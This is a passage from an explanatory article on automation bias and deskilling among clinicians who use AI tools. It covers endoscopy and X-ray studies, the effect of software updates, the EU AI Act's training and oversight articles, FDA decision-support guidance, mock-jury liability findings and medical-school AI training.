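| **Inexperienced endoscopists (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced endoscopists (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The Norwegian trial differs from the Polish study in ways that could explain the different result. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any lapse in attention had time to fade. The Norwegian measure excluded small polyps. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, who may have paid it little attention. The confidence interval for their results still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

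The trial can't show whether the software slowed the inexperienced group's learning. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found that the group's detection rate had barely changed (odds ratio 1.03; 95% CI, 0.79 to 1.34). Similar trainees who had never used the software might have improved more or also stayed the same.

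### Keeping the skill that catches errors

Clinicians need unaided skill even if the AI is always available, because they use it to recognise the AI's errors. In the invented hospital described earlier, the doctor read 32 of the 40 rib films correctly and the software only 20, so knowing the software's error boundary led to 12 more correct readings. If the doctor's own score on those films fell to 20, knowing the boundary would not increase the number of correct readings.

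van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation, and measure performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Neither letter says how many unaided cases would be enough.

Switching off a helpful AI deprives the patient being examined of its benefit. A doctor reading X-rays can avoid this by reading each one unaided before looking at the AI's marks. An endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice to do the same, so recorded examinations may be better for practice.

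Measuring one clinician's unaided skill from ordinary work is also harder than it sounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need

7.85 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820 examinations

by that endoscopist before the change and another 820 after it. A test on recorded cases with known answers would detect a decline much sooner, because every case could contain a polyp that is easy to miss.

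Trainees also need supervisors who question how they use AI, as Abdulnour and colleagues proposed in 2025. If a trainee reports only that a film shows a possible nodule, the supervisor can't tell whether the trainee found it or copied the software's mark. The supervisor might ask what the trainee saw before the mark appeared, which features of the spot suggest a nodule, and what would show that the mark was wrong. These questions are useful even when the mark is correct, because a trainee who accepted it without looking will struggle to answer them, while the outcome would not reveal the lapse.

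### When an update changes the errors

Besides their assembly-line game, Bansal and colleagues published a paper in 2019 on software updates, which can make a user's mental model obsolete. They measured how compatible a new version is with its users' experience:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

They found that an update can make the AI more accurate but the person and AI together less accurate. In the earlier X-ray example, the program misreads ten films in 100, all with a spot beside the end of a rib. The doctor reads those ten unaided, gets eight right, and accepts the program's reading of the other 90, for a total of 98 correct. A new version misreads only six films, but all six show spots in open lung, where the doctor has learned to trust the program. If the doctor carries on as before, the total falls to 8 + 84 = 92. The program's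 own accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but it correctly reads only 84 of the 90 films the old version got right, a compatibility of 93%. The doctor would now do better to accept all its readings.

Before installing an update, a hospital could check for this problem by running both versions on the same stored films and picking out those that only the old version read correctly. If these were few and had nothing in common, a short notice to staff might be enough. If they formed a pattern, such as small spots in open lung, clinicians would need practice on those films before the new version was used on patients. They should also hear which old weaknesses the update has fixed, or they will keep rejecting good advice about ribs.

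Clinicians may also need retraining when the tool has not visibly changed. Penda designed AI Consult so that the language model behind it could be replaced without changing the lights clinicians see. A hospital might change the software's threshold, buy a new X-ray machine or begin to treat a different group of patients, and any of these could change which cases the AI gets wrong. An annual course could come months after such a change. Regular checks on a sample of recent cases could show sooner whether the AI has begun to make new kinds of error, or whether clinicians are accepting more of its wrong advice or rejecting more of its correct advice.

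## What regulators, courts and hospitals require

Practice sessions, follow-up reports and unaided tests take up staff time, so many clinicians will get them only if their hospital has to provide them. European law requires hospitals to take some action on training but largely lets them decide how much to provide and what to cover. The American and British documents described below are mostly advice. Lawsuits may influence clinicians more than the European law or these documents do, because they show clinicians which mistakes are expensive.

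### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system a provider and an organisation that uses one a deployer. For the chest X-ray software, these are the manufacturer and the hospital. Four of its articles bear on training:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies to AI medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4, AI literacy** | Manufacturer and hospital | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 (weakened on 27 July 2026) |
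| **13, instructions for use** | Manufacturer | A manual that the hospital can understand and use | 2 August 2028 |
| **14, human oversight** | Manufacturer | A system that people can oversee, override and stop | 2 August 2028 |
| **26, duties of deployers** | Hospital | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 August 2028 |

All four are binding law, but only the first already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also made Article 4 easier to satisfy. Hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers made the change partly because the stricter duty burdened small companies.

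A hospital must still take account of what its staff already know, how they will use the system and which patients it will affect. Giving radiologists and ward nurses the same lecture would not suit that requirement well. Article 4 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it also covers a hospital that gives its doctors a general chatbot. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, which may make the duty more specific.

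*Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires the manual to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". That should improve some manuals, but a doctor may still forget the warning about ribs.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires manufacturers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to:

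- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular case
- interrupt it safely.

Awareness alone does not always prevent overreliance. Nearly all the students in Skitka's simulated flights knew that their aid could be wrong, yet they followed most of its false prompts. The list also mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so a course built only from it could teach doctors when they may overrule the software but not how often they would be wrong to do so.

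Article 26 comes closest to a duty to train. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The article sets no training hours, syllabus or test. It also requires hospitals to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that wants to learn from missed nodules should keep the logs longer, because a patient may not return with symptoms within six months.

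### Old products and further changes

The July amendments delayed the application of Articles 13, 14 and 26 but did not change their wording. The 2028 date covers most AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

Software already on the market by then can be exempt from these duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a model, including copies sold later. If a manufacturer first sells its X-ray software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, a hospital could buy it in 2029 and still fall outside Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, perhaps including those for some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. How much software stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat an ordinary update as a significant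 change.

By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in those cases. This could limit the manufacturer's duties under Articles 13 and 14, but not the hospital's under Articles 4 and 26.

A larger exemption is possible. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 proposal to free AI medical devices from all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Parliament and the member states rejected it when they agreed the amendments in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expected the question to return in a separate revision of medical-device law, so a hospital planning for 2028 should check the law again before then.

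### The FDA and independent review

In the United States, automation bias affects which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, not what hospitals teach. A 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions:

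1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example from the patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

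The chest X-ray software fails the first condition. The FDA gives the example of software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule, which is a device however good its explanations are. The fourth condition matters more for a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic. That program may avoid regulation as a device if it shows the guideline and test results behind its suggestion.

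The revised guidance discusses automation bias under this fourth condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially in an emergency, when they have little time to review them. Software for time-critical decisions therefore remains a device, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains. A sepsis alarm that calls for treatment within minutes would probably fall into this group. A program whose reasoning the clinician can't see is also more likely to count as a device, according to the training company CITI Program.

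Software can meet the fourth condition if it is meant to let clinicians review the evidence, even if they don't review it or don't understand it. In the Berlin experiments, some students opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still accepted its diagnosis.

The FDA has also become more lenient about certain functions that offer a single clinically appropriate option. Its slides on the guidance describe a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning that the agency chooses not to apply its device rules to these functions. A doctor who sees only one option has no alternative on the screen to compare it with, so it is more important to think of one unprompted.

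Unlike the 2016 law, the guidance isn't binding. It is written for manufacturers and FDA staff, and it doesn't require hospitals to train anyone.

### Advice from accreditors and the NHS

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and researchers. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements, including governance, continuing quality checks and the reporting of safety events. The seventh is education and training suited to each person's role. The guidance is voluntary, though the Joint Commission could make such advice a condition of accreditation.

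In England, the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, then responsible for training NHS staff, published two reports in 2022 on healthcare workers' confidence in AI. The reports, which have no legal force, recommended general education about AI for the whole workforce and further training on particular products for the people who use them. Their stated aim was appropriate confidence rather than more confidence. This is close to calibrated reliance and, unlike Article 14, covers underreliance.

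Of the documents described here, only the EU Act puts a legal duty on hospitals to prepare their staff to use AI.

### What mock juries blame

Courts have decided few cases that show how AI affects a doctor's liability, so researchers have turned to simulated trials. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, with more than 1,300 mock jurors. The jurors read about radiologists being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often such a system is wrong.

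| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| **The AI missed it too** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate** | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| **The AI found it** | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| **The AI found it, and jurors learned its error rate** | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The lung-cancer figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Another summary, 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), seems to swap the first two figures, which makes little difference.

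Jurors blamed the radiologist significantly more when the AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI also missed it, they did not blame the radiologist significantly less than when there was no AI.

When jurors in the brain-bleed case heard that half of the AI's warnings were false, the share who sided with the patient fell by 24 percentage points. In the lung-cancer case, hearing the error rate lowered that share by less than six points.

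A second study, published in 2026 with 282 participants, used only the brain bleed case, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes. A patient with a suspected stroke has a CT scan. The AI flags bleeding, but the radiologist sees none, and the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug that worsens the bleeding and causes permanent injury.

Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. This study built on the earlier one by the same team, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

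The 2025 and 2026 findings are easy to confuse. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article from November, mainly reports the 2025 study's figures of 72.9% and 78.7% and mentions the 2026 finding about double-checking only near the end.

### How verdicts could encourage deference

Suppose an experienced doctor dismisses 100 of the X-ray software's marks as the ends of ribs and is right in 97 cases. To catch the other three, the doctor would have to send all 100 patients for a CT scan. Few of the 97 would sue over a needless scan, but each of the three, if not scanned, could show a jury that the software had found the nodule and the doctor had overruled it. A doctor who worries about this may order every scan, even after learning where the software tends to fail. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the 2025 study, told Axios that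 he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine.

Deferring to AI wouldn't always make care worse, since an accurate AI can be right more often than a clinician who sometimes overrules it. But patients would lose the benefit of a clinician who knows which cases the AI is likely to get wrong and acts on that knowledge.

The verdicts also give doctors more reason to worry about rejecting the software's marks than about missing problems it leaves unmarked. Jurors were most lenient when they knew the AI's error rate and it had also missed the abnormality. A doctor who learned only from lawsuits would therefore take the least care with areas the software leaves unmarked. Training should demand more care there, because experienced readers miss more cancers when the software misses them.

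A second reading could reduce the legal risk if doctors have time for it, although a small majority of the mock jurors still found a breach after two readings. If the first reading comes before the AI's output, reading twice is also a form of cognitive forcing. The legal benefit may be larger than the clinical one, since recording an answer first did little to help the breast radiologists in Milan.

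Hospitals could also measure the software's local error rate and have doctors write down why they overruled it. A note such as "spot continuous with the fourth rib on last year's film" could show a jury that the doctor's decision was reasoned, but the effect of such notes on jurors needs testing.

Neither study shows how jurors would treat a doctor who acted on a false alarm and harmed a patient with needless tests or treatment, because the radiologist in every case had missed a real abnormality. The participants also heard far less than a real jury would. These limits leave the size of the legal pressure uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

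In November 2026, the AMA called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would give juries the error rates that made them more lenient. However, if the shield protected doctors who followed wrong recommendations but not those who overruled correct ones, accepting the advice would be legally safer whether it was right or wrong.

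### What existing programmes test

Stanford University requires all its medical and physician assistant students to study AI. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* describes a public website with readings, contact details for experts, and recorded talks on subjects including the basics of language models and doctors' malpractice risk. Lloyd Minor, the medical school's dean, says students should first understand how the models work, how they differ from an internet search and how to question them. WBUR cites a study in which only 14% of American medical schools had developed a curriculum on generative AI.

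Stanford's requirement ensures that students encounter the material, but the school doesn't appear to have published a minimum number of hours or a test of how students decide when an AI is wrong. Readings and talks can't provide such a test.

Other programmes have come closer to requiring trainees to pass a test with planted AI errors. The medical school in the study by Hayden and colleagues followed its lecture with a diagnostic case, but the chatbot's advice contained no planted errors. Graduates of the 20-hour course in Pakistan did face planted errors, but this was part of a research trial and not a requirement for passing the course.

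WBUR reports a case that would make a good examination. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care doctor in Boston, had a patient on a ventilator whose test result suggested a common bacterial pneumonia. His team wanted to switch to a narrower antibiotic. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had received the same result months earlier and that treatment for that infection hadn't worked. He asked an AI tool whether the test could be a false positive, read its answer and references closely, and kept the broader treatment. Later testing supported his decision.

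A medical school could give half its students a version in which the AI correctly advises doubting the test result, and the other half a version in which it wrongly advises trusting it. The notes would mention the earlier illness in both versions. Examiners could then see which students opened the notes, which accepted the correct advice and which rejected the wrong advice.
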